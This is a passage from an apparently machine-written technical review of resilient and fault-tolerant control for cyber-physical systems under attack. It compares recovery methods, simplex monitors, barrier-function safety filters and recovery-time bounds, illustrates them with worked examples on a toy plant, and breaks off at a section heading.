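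The methods overlap even more. Li and colleagues observe that algorithms for resilient control mostly update existing fault-tolerant ones. It therefore seems fair for Tan and colleagues to group "resilient or fault-tolerant" controllers together, at least for controllers that work by observing errors.

Zhao and colleagues also define a measure of resilience, in which a system is (T, D)-resilient to a given attack if it recovers within time T with a lasting performance loss of at most D. They measure the deepest loss during the attack separately, and this may matter most for safety. For example, a car that swerves out of its lane and quickly returns could have a small T and D even if it hit someone.

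### Repairing the inputs

Lu and colleagues define recovery as a procedure that starts while the plant is outside a target condition and aims to bring it into that condition. The target can differ from normal operation. For a car under attack, it could be standing still on the shoulder.

They divide the methods into shallow recovery, which keeps the same controller and repairs what it receives, and deep recovery, which uses a controller built for recovery. The 30 papers were published between 2014 and 2023. Sixteen cover shallow recovery, 12 cover deep recovery and two deal with supporting problems.

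The simplest shallow method relies on spare sensors. One of the papers describes a car on a straight road, whose four wheels should turn at nearly the same speed. A neural network estimates how suspicious each wheel's sensor is, and the car gives suspicious sensors less weight when it averages the readings. If three sensors read 20 metres per second and an attacker makes the fourth read 32, the plain average is 23. Cutting the fourth sensor's weight to a tenth of the others' brings the average to 20.4, and removing the sensor brings it to 20. The spare can be a different type of sensor, since a camera, a radar and a lidar can all measure the distance to an obstacle. These methods typically need more than half of the sensors to be healthy.

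If there is no spare, the controller can replace the false reading with an estimate from the model. It stores recent readings and commands, and runs the model forward from the last trusted reading to the present, as in the calculation that gave 3.8. In the example plant, the ordinary rule u = −0.7x, limited to commands of size 2, then takes the state from 3.8 to 2.56, 1.28 and 0.64.

That recovery worked so well because the disturbance was zero. With disturbances of up to 1, the estimate could be wrong by 3.64 after three steps and by 7.44 after five, which is more than the distance from 0 to the edge of the safe set. On an unstable plant, rolling forward can replace a real sensor only for a short time, while the sensor is being restored.

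### A controller built for recovery

A deep recovery usually starts from the same rebuilt estimate. In one method that Lu and colleagues describe, a separate controller then finds the sequence of commands that minimises an objective function while satisfying the plant model, keeping every predicted state safe and reaching the target by a deadline.

Suppose the example plant has to get from 3.8 to 0 in three steps with the smallest total command. The best commands are −2, −2 and about −1.29, which take the state to 2.56, 1.07 and 0. With the ordinary controller, the state would still be 0.64 after three steps, so the gain here is small. The gain should be larger when the target is unlike normal operation. For example, a controller tuned to follow a lane may be of little use for stopping on the shoulder.

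A later version penalises the squares of the deviations and commands. Its designers say this gives a smoother path. They compared it with the earlier deep method and with shallow recovery on five systems, including aircraft pitch control and a quadrotor drone, under biased, delayed and replayed sensor readings.

Lu and colleagues expect deep recovery to be the sounder approach, but they call this an intuitive judgement and say the field still needs an agreed measure of soundness. They also point out that every surveyed paper assumes the recovery module is perfectly safe. This is a large assumption if the attacker is already inside the controller.

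The attack may also continue during recovery. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) therefore requires the supervising controller, after detecting an attack, to steer the system into a region where the attacker cannot interfere, by a route that does not expose it to further attacks.

### Restarts and diverse replicas

If malware has taken over the controller, repairing the sensor data will not help. Restarting the controller from a clean copy is a remedy, but it leaves the plant uncontrolled during the restart.

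Restarting can still work because physical systems have inertia. A controller typically runs its cycle between once and a thousand times a second, and a heavy machine hardly moves during one cycle. In the example plant, suppose the state is 2, the worst disturbance of 1 continues, and the actuator delivers nothing for one step. The state rises to 3.4, and the controller can still bring it back. After a second step without actuation, the state is 5.08, just outside the range of ±5 that a controller can hold against the worst disturbance.

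The simplex architecture uses a simple, verified controller to keep the plant stable while the complex main controller reboots. This form of deep recovery assumes that the attacker cannot reach the simple controller.

BFT++ uses several copies of the same controller instead. The name refers to Byzantine fault tolerance, an older method in which replicated computers outvote any that misbehave. Voting works against random faults, but identical copies have identical weaknesses, so one malicious input can take over all of them. Mertoguno and colleagues explain how BFT++, originally developed at the US Office of Naval Research, gets round this:

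1. Engineers compile the same program differently for each copy, or run the copies on different types of processor. An input that hijacks one copy will then almost certainly make another crash.
2. The crash serves as the alarm. No model of the plant or of the malware is necessary.
3. A backup copy receives every input one or more cycles late, through a queue. When another copy crashes, the malicious input is still in the queue, and the system deletes it.
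4. The backup takes over, and the system restores the other copies from its state.

This works if

T_crash ≤ D × T_sc ≤ T_d − T_r

where T_crash is the time from the attack to the crash, D is the length of the queue in cycles, T_sc is the length of a cycle, T_d is the longest loss of control the plant can tolerate, and T_r is the time needed to restore a copy. The queue has to be long enough to hold the malicious input until the crash, but short enough for the plant to survive the wait and the restoration.

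Mertoguno, in *Security, Resilience and Artificial Intelligence in Cyber Physical Systems*, considers a control loop that runs 100 times a second, like the inner flight-control loop of a Boeing 747. A queue of one control cycle lasts 10 milliseconds, during which a 1 GHz processor performs ten million clock cycles. Even if the malicious input arrives at a bad time, at least a million clock cycles remain for the hijacked program to crash. Mertoguno believes the plant can tolerate the one or two control cycles it must then go without control.

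The research organisation MITRE tested the design on a vacuum gripper holding a puck. If the backup took over too slowly, the gripper would lose suction and drop the puck. The gripper kept working throughout a synthetic attack that included repeated exploits, and the crashed controllers recovered. The test demonstrates the timing well, although a gripper loses suction gradually and so tolerates delay fairly well.

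BFT++ protects only against attacks that hijack the program. If an attacker makes the example plant's sensor read −2, every copy will correctly compute the same harmful command of 1.4, and none will crash.

An attacker can also exploit the recovery by sending the same malicious input repeatedly, which keeps the controllers restarting. Mertoguno and colleagues address this with a filter, which they call a shim, that blocks inputs already known to have caused a crash. The filter can use the copy of the input captured in the queue.

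YOLO ("You Only Live Once"), developed at Columbia University, lets a controller recover from an attack without first detecting an error. It restarts the controller from read-only memory at regular intervals and changes the program's layout each time so that the same exploit should not work twice. An attacker who gets in keeps control only until the next restart. YOLO is cheaper because it needs no spare controllers, but Mertoguno and colleagues consider its protection less certain. It also loses the controller's stored state at every restart.

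### What a restart costs

Restarts also use processor time, which small embedded computers may not have. *REPOSE* (Banerjee and Hasan, 2026) calculates this time for a processor that runs several control tasks, each with its own deadline. Restarting a task adds one full run, and clearing the memory it has used adds a fraction of a run, set at 20% in the paper's tests. For a task that takes 4 milliseconds, a restart with cleanup therefore adds 4.8 milliseconds. A processor that is 80% busy has only 2 milliseconds to spare in every 10, so the restart may make this task or another one late.

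This matters less if the plant can tolerate a late command. Banerjee and Hasan generated 5,000 sets of ten tasks and checked whether security operations would fit. At 80% load, the operations failed to fit the schedule 29% of the time if the tasks could never miss a deadline, but only 0.06% of the time if they could miss a few. If nothing fits, REPOSE raises an alarm and leaves the decision to an administrator.

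They also simulated two masses connected by springs and dampers. An attacker corrupted the controller's input at 2 seconds, the recovery began at 3 seconds, and the security operations took another half second. Cleaning the memory alone left the system in an unsafe state, because the controller had already computed a wrong state from the bad input. A restart alone brought the system close to its proper path, and doing both brought it back completely. The restart was the quicker part of this recovery, since two-thirds of the time from the attack to the return of correct control had passed before it began.

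## Designs that fall between robust and resilient

Many practical designs combine a guarantee fixed in advance with some reaction while the plant is running. Describing these designs by when they act, what they must observe and which events they cover is more useful than labelling them "robust" or "resilient", partly because researchers use those labels inconsistently.

### One controller for every listed fault

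The rule u = −0.93x, which tolerated a worn actuator, is passive fault-tolerant control in its simplest form. Such a rule covers only the faults the designer anticipated, so many researchers dismiss passive designs.

*Deep Learning-Based, Passive Fault Tolerant Control* (Wardell, 2020) lists the effects of faults and attacks instead of their causes. A sensor reading can be too high, too low, noisy, cyclical, stuck or missing, and so can the command that an actuator carries out. Wardell argues that even an attack nobody has seen before should produce one of these 12 effects or a combination of them.

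Wardell trained a neural network on simulations of these effects and built it into a controller for four connected water tanks with two pumps, a standard test problem. In 63 simulated tests, he compared this controller with an active controller that relies on residuals. After losing proper control of the water level, the active controller typically took about 48 time steps to regain it, while the neural-network controller typically took two.

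The gap between the network and the active controller was wider in 20 further tests modelled on Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges while their sensors showed normal speeds. In these tests, the tank's sensor kept showing the target level of 10 cm while the attack disturbed the pump. The active controller had not regained control by the end of ten tests, and in three it never identified the attack correctly. The network took at most 20 steps to regain control.

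The tests used the same 12 effects as the training data, so they are weak evidence about effects outside the list. Wardell also left out pumps that are stuck or dead, because no controller can manage those without a spare. His controller is passive only in that it has no separate alarm. At every step, the network chooses among internal models for a healthy plant, a faulty sensor, a faulty pump, and both faults at once. This choice is a diagnosis, which took two to four steps in the Stuxnet-like tests and works only if the attack leaves some trace in the network's inputs.

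### Spare actuators

In July 2021, a software failure fired the thrusters of the Nauka module, which had docked with the International Space Station. The station rotated 540°, and other thrusters had to counteract Nauka's until the module ran out of fuel. Bouvier (2023), in *Understanding resilience*, uses this case to introduce a theory he developed with Ornik, which covers actuators that may produce any output in their range, whatever the controller commands.

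Bouvier and Ornik call a system resilient if it can still reach its target after an attacker takes control of an actuator. The simplest systems in the theory stay still unless an actuator moves them. To survive the loss of any one actuator, they need at least 2n + 1 actuators, where n is the number of state variables. A system with one state variable therefore needs three. The attacker controls one, the second cancels it, and the third moves the system. If all three are equally strong and the lost one pushes the wrong way, the system moves with a net strength of 1 instead of 3 and takes three times as long to arrive. Bouvier measures resilience by the worst-case ratio of the travel time before the loss to the travel time after it, which here is 1/3.

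The designer chooses the number of actuators, but the controller also has to identify the lost actuator and read its output in real time. Suppose the example plant has five equal actuators with a total range of 2, and an attacker takes over one of them. The other four can deliver 1.6. If the controller can read the attacker's output, it uses up to 0.4 to cancel it and has 1.2 left, which is just enough to keep the state within 1 against ordinary disturbances. Without the reading, the attacker and the disturbance could together push the state to 1.4. Cancelling the growth of that deviation takes 1.68, more than the 1.6 available.

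Adding a sixth actuator while keeping the total range the same turns the resilient design into a robust one, because the controller no longer needs the reading or an alarm. The fixed rule u = −1.44x, divided equally among all six actuators, keeps the state within about 1.33 before and after the takeover, whichever actuator the attacker holds.

Reaching a target is also a weaker requirement than staying safe, because the definition does not require the state to stay in the safe set on the way. Bouvier notes that the journey may take orders of magnitude longer after the loss, so a drone could run out of battery before it arrives.

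### Relaxing the requirements

Chamon, Amice and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Control*, describe robust systems as "hard to break" and resilient ones as "easy to fix". Their controller copes with a severe disruption by lowering its own standards. It minimises

J(z) + E[h(s(ξ))], subject to gᵢ(z, ξ) ≤ sᵢ(ξ) for every requirement i and disruption ξ

Here z is the plan and J is its cost. The plan meets requirement i in full if gᵢ is at most 0, and the slack sᵢ is the amount by which the plan may fall short. The function h penalizes the slack, and E averages that penalty over the possible disruptions.

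Suppose the example plant is at 3, there is no disturbance, and product quality requires the next deviation to be at most 1. Even the full command of −2 leaves a deviation of 1.6, so a controller that enforces this limit as a hard constraint has no solution. Suppose instead that the controller minimizes u² + 3s², where u is the command and s is the amount by which the next deviation exceeds 1. The best command is then −1.95, which leaves a deviation of 1.65. If the penalty on the excess is s² instead of 3s², the best command is −1.3, which leaves a deviation of 2.3.

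A low penalty can also make the controller miss a requirement that it could have met. From x = 2, a command of −1.4 would meet the requirement. With a penalty of s², the controller commands −0.7 and the plant ends up at 1.7.

In one simulation, a box of unknown mass blocked a quadrotor's path to its target. The robust plan succeeded only with the light box. The resilient controller exceeded its thrust limit to push the medium box almost all the way, and it stopped short with the heavy box. Chamon and colleagues note that if the hardware sets the thrust limit, only the robust solution is practical.

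They show that robustness is the special case of this method in which any violation, however small, incurs the same fixed penalty. They suggest keeping that fixed penalty for critical requirements and relaxing the others, rather than replacing robustness. In a chemical plant, staying within the safe set could be a hard requirement and product quality a soft one.

That separation matters even more under attack. If the penalty is quadratic, the method permits larger violations for less likely disruptions, other things being equal. This is sensible for accidents, but an attacker may choose a disruption precisely because the plan tolerates the largest violation there.

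### A simple controller in reserve

The simplex architecture can keep a plant stable during a restart, and it can also guard permanently against a controller that nobody can verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller (which may be a neural network), a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In the paper's pendulum experiment, the monitor switches to the safe controller when the state leaves the region from which that controller can recover it.

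In the example plant, the rule u = −0.7x, limited to commands of size 2, can hold any state up to 5. But a monitor that switches to this rule only after the state passes 5 will be too late. From 4.9, a command of +2 and a push of 1 take the state to 8.88 in one step. The monitor must therefore check each command before it reaches the actuator, or switch as early as 1.67, from which even the worst command and push lead only to 5.

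Nesti and colleagues recognise this problem. They left the one-step prediction out of their pendulum controller because time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They report that the problem never occurred in their experiments.

Nesti and colleagues also tested the architecture on a rover driving along a corridor. A neural network steered, while a safe system in an isolated part of the computer used laser distance readings to limit the speed near obstacles. They simulated an attack by doubling the network's output. The rover began to weave, but the safe system slowed it whenever it came too close to a wall, and it reached the end of the course without an emergency stop. The attack was mild, and they concede that it may not count as a proper cyber-attack.

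The monitor does not need to know whether a bug, poor training or an intruder produced the dangerous command. It does need a correct picture of the plant, and some further conditions have to hold. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, set out three:

- The monitor never approves an unsafe action.
- The plant starts in a region where a safe action always exists, and that action keeps it in the region.
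- The safety software operates within the conditions for which its guarantees hold.

In an earlier version for self-driving cars, the safety layer could override the neural network only with a full stop, which could make the car perform much worse even when the network was working correctly. Bansal and colleagues reduce this loss of performance by first sending the violated constraint back to the network so that it can propose another action. The safety layer overrides the network only if the second proposal is also unsafe.

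### Safety filters and barrier functions

A safety filter can also make a small correction to a command instead of handing control to another controller. Many filters do this with a control barrier function h(x), which is positive inside the region to be protected and zero at its edge. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the defining condition. At every state in the region, some permitted command u must satisfy

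ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command, and α is a function that is 0 at 0 and increases from there. The value of h works as a safety margin. The margin may shrink, but the limit on how fast it shrinks gets stricter as it gets smaller, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. For a plant that works in steps, the condition becomes

h(x(k+1)) ≥ β(h(x(k)))

where β is another function of the same kind. The filter then picks the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies the condition.

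For the example plant, take h(x) = 5 − |x| and β(h) = h/2, and require the condition to hold for every push of up to 1. The plant can then lose at most half its margin in one step. At x = 3 the margin is 2, so the next state must not exceed 4, which requires 3.6 + u + 1 ≤ 4, or u ≤ −0.6. The filter leaves a proposed command of −1 unchanged but changes +2 to −0.6. If the worst push then takes the state to 4, the highest permitted command falls to −1.3, and it approaches −2 as the state approaches 5.

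A filter that only required the next state to stay within 5 would still permit a command of +0.4 at x = 3. It would intervene less often but more abruptly. Wang and colleagues warn that filters that switch at the boundary can cause erratic motion if the main controller keeps driving the plant back to the boundary.

The barrier must start from 5, the largest deviation that a controller can hold against the worst push, rather than from 6, the edge of the safe set. Finding a valid barrier therefore means finding the point of no return, or a cautious estimate of it. Wang and colleagues call finding a barrier much harder than using one, and there is no universal formula for it.

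For systems with few state variables, engineers can compute the largest safe region numerically. Wang and colleagues do this for a model car with five state variables on a race track. The region shrinks away from the edge of the track as the car speeds up, because it needs more room to stop or turn. For larger systems, Wang and colleagues recommend learning-based methods, which makes the guarantee depend on a learned component again. Nesti and colleagues advise certifying such a network in some way before using it in a safety monitor.

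A barrier also depends on the model of the plant. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to cases where the plant's behaviour differs from the model. But if an attacker corrupts the sensors, the filter will calculate the margin for the wrong state.

### Reacting to danger instead of error

The table compares these designs, using the example plant for the spare actuators.

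| Design | When it acts | What it must observe | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule | At every step, in the same way | The state | Faults on the designer's list |
| Wardell's network | A few steps after the fault begins | Readings and past commands that still reflect the fault | 12 effects, except stuck or dead pumps |
| Five actuators | As soon as it reads the lost actuator's output | The state, which actuator is lost, and its live output | Any output from any one actuator |
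| Six actuators | At every step, in the same way | The state | Any output from any one actuator |
| Relaxed requirements | When planning, or at each step if it replans | The disruption, if it replans | Disruptions with known probabilities |
| Simplex | Before the state leaves the recoverable region | The state | Any output from the complex controller |
| Barrier filter | When a command would use up the margin too fast | The state and the proposed command | Any proposed command, with disturbances up to the bound |

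Simplex and barrier filters react while the plant is running, as resilient controllers do, but they respond to the plant's distance from danger and can act before any error occurs. Tan and colleagues' argument is about controllers that correct errors after observing them. Its premise that correction can come too late does not apply to a correctly designed filter within its stated bounds, because the filter intervenes while a safe command still exists. The premise about hidden errors still applies, because both designs need to know the true state.

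### Two modes

Zhu and Başar instead define robustness as keeping the system in its working mode, and resilience as returning it from the failure mode. By this definition, a Simplex monitor that switches controllers before the system fails contributes to robustness, even though it measures the plant's state and reacts to it.

Their model has two probabilities. In each period, a working system fails with probability φ_WF, and a failed system recovers with probability φ_FW. The long-run share of time in failure is then

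φ_WF / (φ_WF + φ_FW)

Suppose a sturdy design has a 0.1% chance of failing each day and, once it has failed, a 5% chance of recovering each day. A design that is quick to repair has a 1% chance of failing and a 50% chance of recovering. Both spend 1.96% of their time in failure, so neither is better on this measure. A system that never fails does not need resilience. Zhu and Başar add that robustness becomes secondary if a system recovers perfectly from any event.

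Their division of events between robustness and resilience fits this model. They call events that robustness should handle "inelastic" and events left to resilience "elastic". Elastic events include those that are unlikely, hard to foresee or expensive to prevent. Some events could go in either group, and the designer decides by weighing costs and benefits against the system's requirements.

In one study, the designer of an infrastructure network divides a budget between strengthening links before a disruption and repairing them afterwards. If the expected disruption is mild, the designer should spend most of the budget on a strong network at the start. If it is catastrophic, the designer should build a minimal network and save the rest of the budget for rebuilding. This advice is reasonable for links that can be rebuilt.

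### Failures that nobody can reverse

Zhu and Başar compare robustness to the body's innate defences and resilience to its ability to adapt after an infection. But some infections are fatal, and the two-mode model does not include fatal failures, because every failure eventually ends in recovery as long as φ_FW is above zero.

The comparison changes with a third state, catastrophe, which the system can never leave. The system could get there in two simple ways. A fixed share of failures could be catastrophic at once, as when a car swerves into oncoming traffic, or the danger could build up for as long as the failure lasts, as when a tank slowly overheats.

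| | Sturdy design | Quick-to-repair design |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of time in failure, without catastrophes | 1.96% | 1.96% |
| Average time to catastrophe, if 2% of failures are catastrophic at once | 140 years | 14 years |
| Average time to catastrophe, if each day in failure carries a 0.1% risk | About 140 years | About 140 years |

If a failure can cause catastrophe immediately, only the number of failures matters, and the quick-to-repair design fails about ten times as often. Better recovery does not help, so even if this design always recovered within a day, the average time to catastrophe would still be about 14 years. But if the danger builds up over time, recovering ten times as fast helps about as much as failing a tenth as often.

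The long-run share of time in failure also stops being useful, because both designs end in catastrophe if they run long enough. A designer would have to compare the risk of catastrophe over a fixed period. If 2% of failures are immediately catastrophic, the risk over ten years is about 7% for the sturdy design and 51% for the other.

Zhu and Başar's division of events needs another criterion, whether the harm can be undone. For example, they count cyber insurance as a form of resilience, but insurance can only pay for a damaged pump, not reverse a death. An event that causes immediate, irreversible harm belongs with robustness, even if it is unlikely and expensive to prevent, provided that a robust design exists. This criterion extends their model more than it refutes it, since they say the model can have more states and want designers to consider how critical a system is.

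### Unknown threats

The designer of a barrier filter has to foresee how large an effect can be, but not what will cause it. The filter changes a command of +2 to −0.6 whether the command comes from a familiar bug or a new kind of malware. Wardell's list of effects relies on the same idea. Zhu and Başar also claim that resilience is the only option against unforeseen events, which is too strong if only the cause is unforeseen.

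Resilience also requires foresight, because a system can use a spare actuator, a live reading of its output or a clean copy of the controller's program only if someone provided it before the event.

The claim is much stronger for effects that exceed the bound. No design covers every event, because the designer may have set the bound too low, left something out of the model or wrongly assumed that an attacker could not reach some component. In these cases a robust guarantee no longer applies, and any protection has to come from a response.

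The earlier case of a steady push of 2 on the example plant shows how the two can work together. No controller can contain a worst-case push of that size, so operators have to remove its source. Without any control, the state would pass 6 at the third step. The rule u = −0.7x delays this until the sixth. If the push returns to its normal range at step four, when the state is 4.32, the controller can still bring the plant back. One step later the state is 5.18, and the controller can no longer do so. The operators therefore have four steps to notice the push, find its source and cut it off.

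## When recovery comes too late

The operators of the example plant had four time steps to find the source of a steady push of 2 and cut it off. Every recovery has a deadline like this. The first premise of Tan and colleagues' claim is that some recoveries will miss their deadlines even when every part of the defence works as designed.

### The time budget

A recovery has four stages: detection, diagnosis, the switch to a clean controller or a repaired input, and the plant's physical return to where it should be. The first three have to finish before the plant reaches the point of no return:

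T_detect + T_diagnose + T_switch ≤ T_no-return

The physical return happens after this deadline, but it determines how soon the plant can survive another attack.

Suppose the example plant, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k), runs under the tighter rule u = −1.2x, which keeps the state between −1 and 1. The state is 1 when an attacker starts replacing every command with 0, and the disturbance stays at its worst value of 1. Over the next four steps, the state grows to 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and 7.44.

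If the full command of −2 returns when the state is 3.64, the next states are 3.37, 3.04 and 2.65, and the plant recovers although the push continues. If it returns one step later, at 5.37, the state creeps up to 5.44, 5.53 and 5.64, and passes 6 six steps after control came back. For most of that time the attacker is gone, the controller is working correctly and the plant is still in its safe set, but it is already lost, because the state is above 5 and the push continues. (If the push happened to stop, the controller could still bring the state back from 5.37, but nobody can rely on that.)

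The controller therefore has two steps to act. The residual alarm described earlier detects this attack after one step, because the controller expects a reading of 0 and receives 2.2. That leaves one step for diagnosis and switching. In the earlier example of weighing alerts, it took three alerts to be nearly certain of an attack. A controller that waited for the third alert here would act at 5.37, which is too late.

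The deadline for recovery depends on the plant's state when the attack starts and on what the attacker does. The table gives the largest deviation from which the plant can survive a loss of control if the worst-case push continues throughout.

| Steps without correct control | Attacker sets the command to 0 | Attacker sends the worst command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.94 | None |
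| 3 | 0.79 | None |

An alarm set at the limit of 6 is useless in this plant because it first sounds when the state is already at 7.44. An alarm set at 5 first sounds at 5.37, which is also too late. If the command is stuck at 0 and the response takes one more step, the alarm has to sound by the time the state reaches 3.33. The state can jump past a threshold between readings, so the threshold has to be set lower, at about 1.94.

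Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas (2022), in *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees*, make the same point for plants that change continuously. Their first alarm checks whether the state is heading outwards at the edge of the safe set. They prove that it never misses an attack that could push the plant out, but any delay in the response would still let the plant leave. They therefore move the check to an inner region, where the alarm sounds if the state approaches the edge faster than a healthy controller would allow. Attacks that cannot cause harm do not trigger it.

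Setting an alarm to sound earlier also makes false alarms more frequent. *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024) counts each false alarm as an extra attack, because a false alarm disturbs the plant in the same way. The paper also treats the detection time as random and looks for bounds on the plant's average behaviour. Such a bound may be enough for product quality, but it does not rule out a single slow detection that lets the plant reach a state from which it cannot recover.

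### Attacks that use up the margin first

An attacker who knows the alarm threshold can manipulate the plant before triggering the alarm. *RISK* (Abbas, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes a water tank that holds 100 units, is normally filled to 80, and has an alarm that sounds at 90. In normal operation, the level peaks at about 95 after an alarm, so the recovery procedure seems adequate.

The attacker first slows the drain pump a little, then opens the inlet further. When the tank level is between 88 and 90, the attacker opens the inlet fully and stops the drain. The alarm sounds and the attacker loses access, but the control system checks the level and responds only at intervals, so the level is at 96 when recovery begins. The inlet valve takes about 3 seconds to close, and the level rises by 1.5 units a second during that time, adding 4.5 units. Recovery had to begin by 95.5 to keep the level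 from passing 100, so the tank overflows.

Abbas and colleagues call such attacks "too-late-to-recover". The attacker does not have to hide, disable the recovery or find a mistake in it. Sometimes the recovery itself is dangerous. In another of their examples, the operator of an overheating reactor follows the procedure and vents gas to a scrubber to be neutralised. By then the attacker has made the reactor produce so much gas that the scrubber may let some of it out untreated.

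A tool built to find attacks where recovery comes too late was run on three testbeds: a miniature factory, and simulated chemical and water-treatment processes with real controllers. Recovery came too late in 392 of the 517 scenarios (76%). Because the tool was built to find such cases, this figure does not estimate how often real attacks would succeed. Two other attack generators, which were not designed to take recovery into account, produced such cases only 7% and 8% of the time.

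Two published detectors raised the alarm in time in only 28% and 20% of the 392 cases. Abbas and colleagues then gave each testbed earlier alarms, limits on how fast actuators could change, and additional recovery actions, without tailoring these to the attacks. The number of unrecoverable cases fell to 111, so these changes could have prevented most of the original failures. An automated agent carried out the recovery throughout, so none of the failures came from a slow operator.

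"Too late" here means that the plant's existing recovery procedure fails, although some other action might still work, so its meaning is narrower than that of the point of no return. Abbas and colleagues also studied the steam boiler of a commercial fertilizer plant, using a simulator and the plant's own control programs. Their simulated attacker raised the burner's firing rate from 60% to 80%, which slowly lowered the water level, and then began to close the feedwater valve just before the alarm. The recovery procedure ran exactly as written and failed, but an automatic emergency shutdown stopped the boiler before any harm was done.

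The plant's engineers confirmed the weakness and changed their guidance, partly to intervene earlier. The attack would have caused an unplanned stop in production. The three testbeds had no independent shutdown system, so their results do not show how many of the 392 attacks such a system would have stopped.

### How much margin one recovery needs

Designers can calculate in advance how far from danger a plant must stay for recovery to succeed. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) does this for a single system. It describes ten existing designs, including Simplex, BFT++ and YOLO, as versions of one cycle in which something goes wrong with the controller, the system restores or replaces it, and normal operation resumes.

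As in a barrier filter, a safety function h(x) measures how far the plant is from danger. The plant starts with h at or above a margin c. In the simplest version, the designer has to establish two rates:

- Whatever command the attacker sends, h falls no faster than c/η.
- Under the restored controller, h rises at a rate of at least c/τ until it is back to c.

An attack of length η can then use up at most the whole margin, and the plant is ready for the next attack after a further time τ. For example, if the margin c is 6 and h can fall by at most 2 per second, the controller has to recover within 3 seconds.

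One case study is a car with adaptive cruise control that must stay at least 2 units of distance behind another car. Its controller runs in cycles of 0.1 seconds. With BFT++, an attacker can take over the controller for two cycles in the worst case, and restoring it can take another two. To stay safe during those 0.4 seconds, the car has to keep a distance of 2.8 units. It then needs at least four normal cycles before the next attack.

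A distance margin alone is not enough, because a car that is closing in will continue to do so for a while after correct control returns. Al Maruf and colleagues therefore also require the gap to be widening at a minimum rate when the attack starts. In the attack they simulated, the distance shrank by about 0.11, much less than the 0.8 they had set aside.

The example plant could not use BFT++ with a control cycle of one step, because the attacker would send hostile commands for two steps and the plant can survive at most one.

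### Several subsystems at once

A building or power network has many controllers, and an attacker may compromise several of them in any order. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (Badr and Al Maruf, 2025) derives a condition that covers all these cases with one sum.

Subsystem i has state x_i and command u_i, and its state changes at the rate f_i(x) + g_i(x)u_i. Here x is the state of the whole plant, so the subsystems can affect each other. Let û_i be the command that a healthy controller would send. Badr and Al Maruf assume that h is at least c when the attacks begin, and that healthy controllers would push h back up whenever it is between 0 and c. They then define

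ρ_i = the lowest value of (∂h/∂x_i) g_i(x) (u_i − û_i)

over all states with h between 0 and c and all commands the actuator can carry out. This is a negative number. It measures how fast wrong commands in subsystem i can reduce h, compared with correct ones. If the recovery time of subsystem i is at most T_i, the derivation goes as follows.

1. To leave the safe set, the plant has to pass through the region where h is between 0 and c. Start the clock at the last moment when h equals c. At a later time t, h(t) = c + ∫ ḣ ds, where ḣ is the rate at which h changes.
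2. Split this rate into what healthy controllers would do and what the attacker adds: ḣ = Σ (∂h/∂x_i)(f_i + g_i û_i) + Σ (∂h/∂x_i) g_i (u_i − û_i).
3. The first sum is at least zero, because healthy controllers push h up in this region. Leaving it out can only lower the estimate, so h(t) ≥ c + Σ ∫ (∂h/∂x_i) g_i (u_i − û_i) ds.
4. Subsystem i adds nothing to the remaining sum while its controller is healthy, because u_i then equals û_i. During an attack it adds at least ρ_i per unit of time, for at most T_i. Its integral is therefore at least ρ_i T_i.
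5. Adding up the subsystems gives h(t) ≥ c + Σ ρ_i T_i.

The plant is therefore safe if

c + Σ ρ_i T_i ≥ 0

The result holds whether the attacks coincide, overlap or follow one another, as long as the attacker compromises each subsystem at most once. Suppose c is 6 and two subsystems have ρ values of −2 and −1 per second. If the attacker could compromise only one of them, the first could take up to 3 seconds to recover and the second up to 6. If the attacker compromises both and they take that long, the possible loss is 12, twice the margin. Recovery times of 1.5 and 3 seconds would satisfy the condition.

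The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a plant that fails it may still be safe. It leaves out the help from healthy controllers and treats every attack as doing its worst damage from start to finish.

The assumption about healthy controllers is also stronger than it looks, because the designer has to know the point of no return in advance, as with a barrier filter. In the example plant, the designer would have to choose h so that it reaches zero at some point below 5.

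### Three heated rooms

Badr and Al Maruf test their method on a simulation of three connected rooms whose average temperature must stay between 15 and 20°C. The outside temperature is −1°C. The safety function is (average − 15) × (20 − average), and the margin c is 5. The simulated rooms change temperature much faster than real ones, so the recovery times are fractions of a second.

The heating controls in the first two rooms have a much wider range than the one in the third. The worst loss rates in the first two rooms are about 409 and 395 per second, compared with 24 in the third, so Badr and Al Maruf give the first two a recovery time of 0.0092 seconds and the third 0.1009 seconds. They simulate simultaneous, sequential and partly overlapping attacks on the three rooms, and the average temperature stays in the permitted range in each case.

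In another run, they attack all the rooms at once with longer recovery times, and the average temperature falls below 15°C. They attribute this to the third room, which takes 0.140 seconds to recover while the others take 0.0116 seconds. But all three rooms take longer to recover than in the safe runs, so the comparison does not isolate the third room's effect.

The safe runs do not satisfy the condition derived above, because the possible losses add up to about 9.8 and the margin is only 5. Badr and Al Maruf use a less pessimistic version, which divides the margin into eight bands and uses a separate loss rate for each. For an attack on the first room alone, this raises the longest permitted recovery time from 0.0122 to 0.0187 seconds. They report a total loss of 4.85 for all three rooms, just under the margin, but their formula and table of loss rates give about 8.3. The theorem therefore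 does not guarantee safety in these runs, even though the rooms stayed safe. This does not affect the derivation, but the case study shows only that longer recovery times can turn a safe outcome into an unsafe one.

For repeated attacks, the guarantee also requires that the plant have time τ to rebuild its margin after every subsystem has recovered and before the next round of attacks begins. In the simulation, τ is 3 seconds, about 30 times the recovery time of the slowest room.

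### Slow plants

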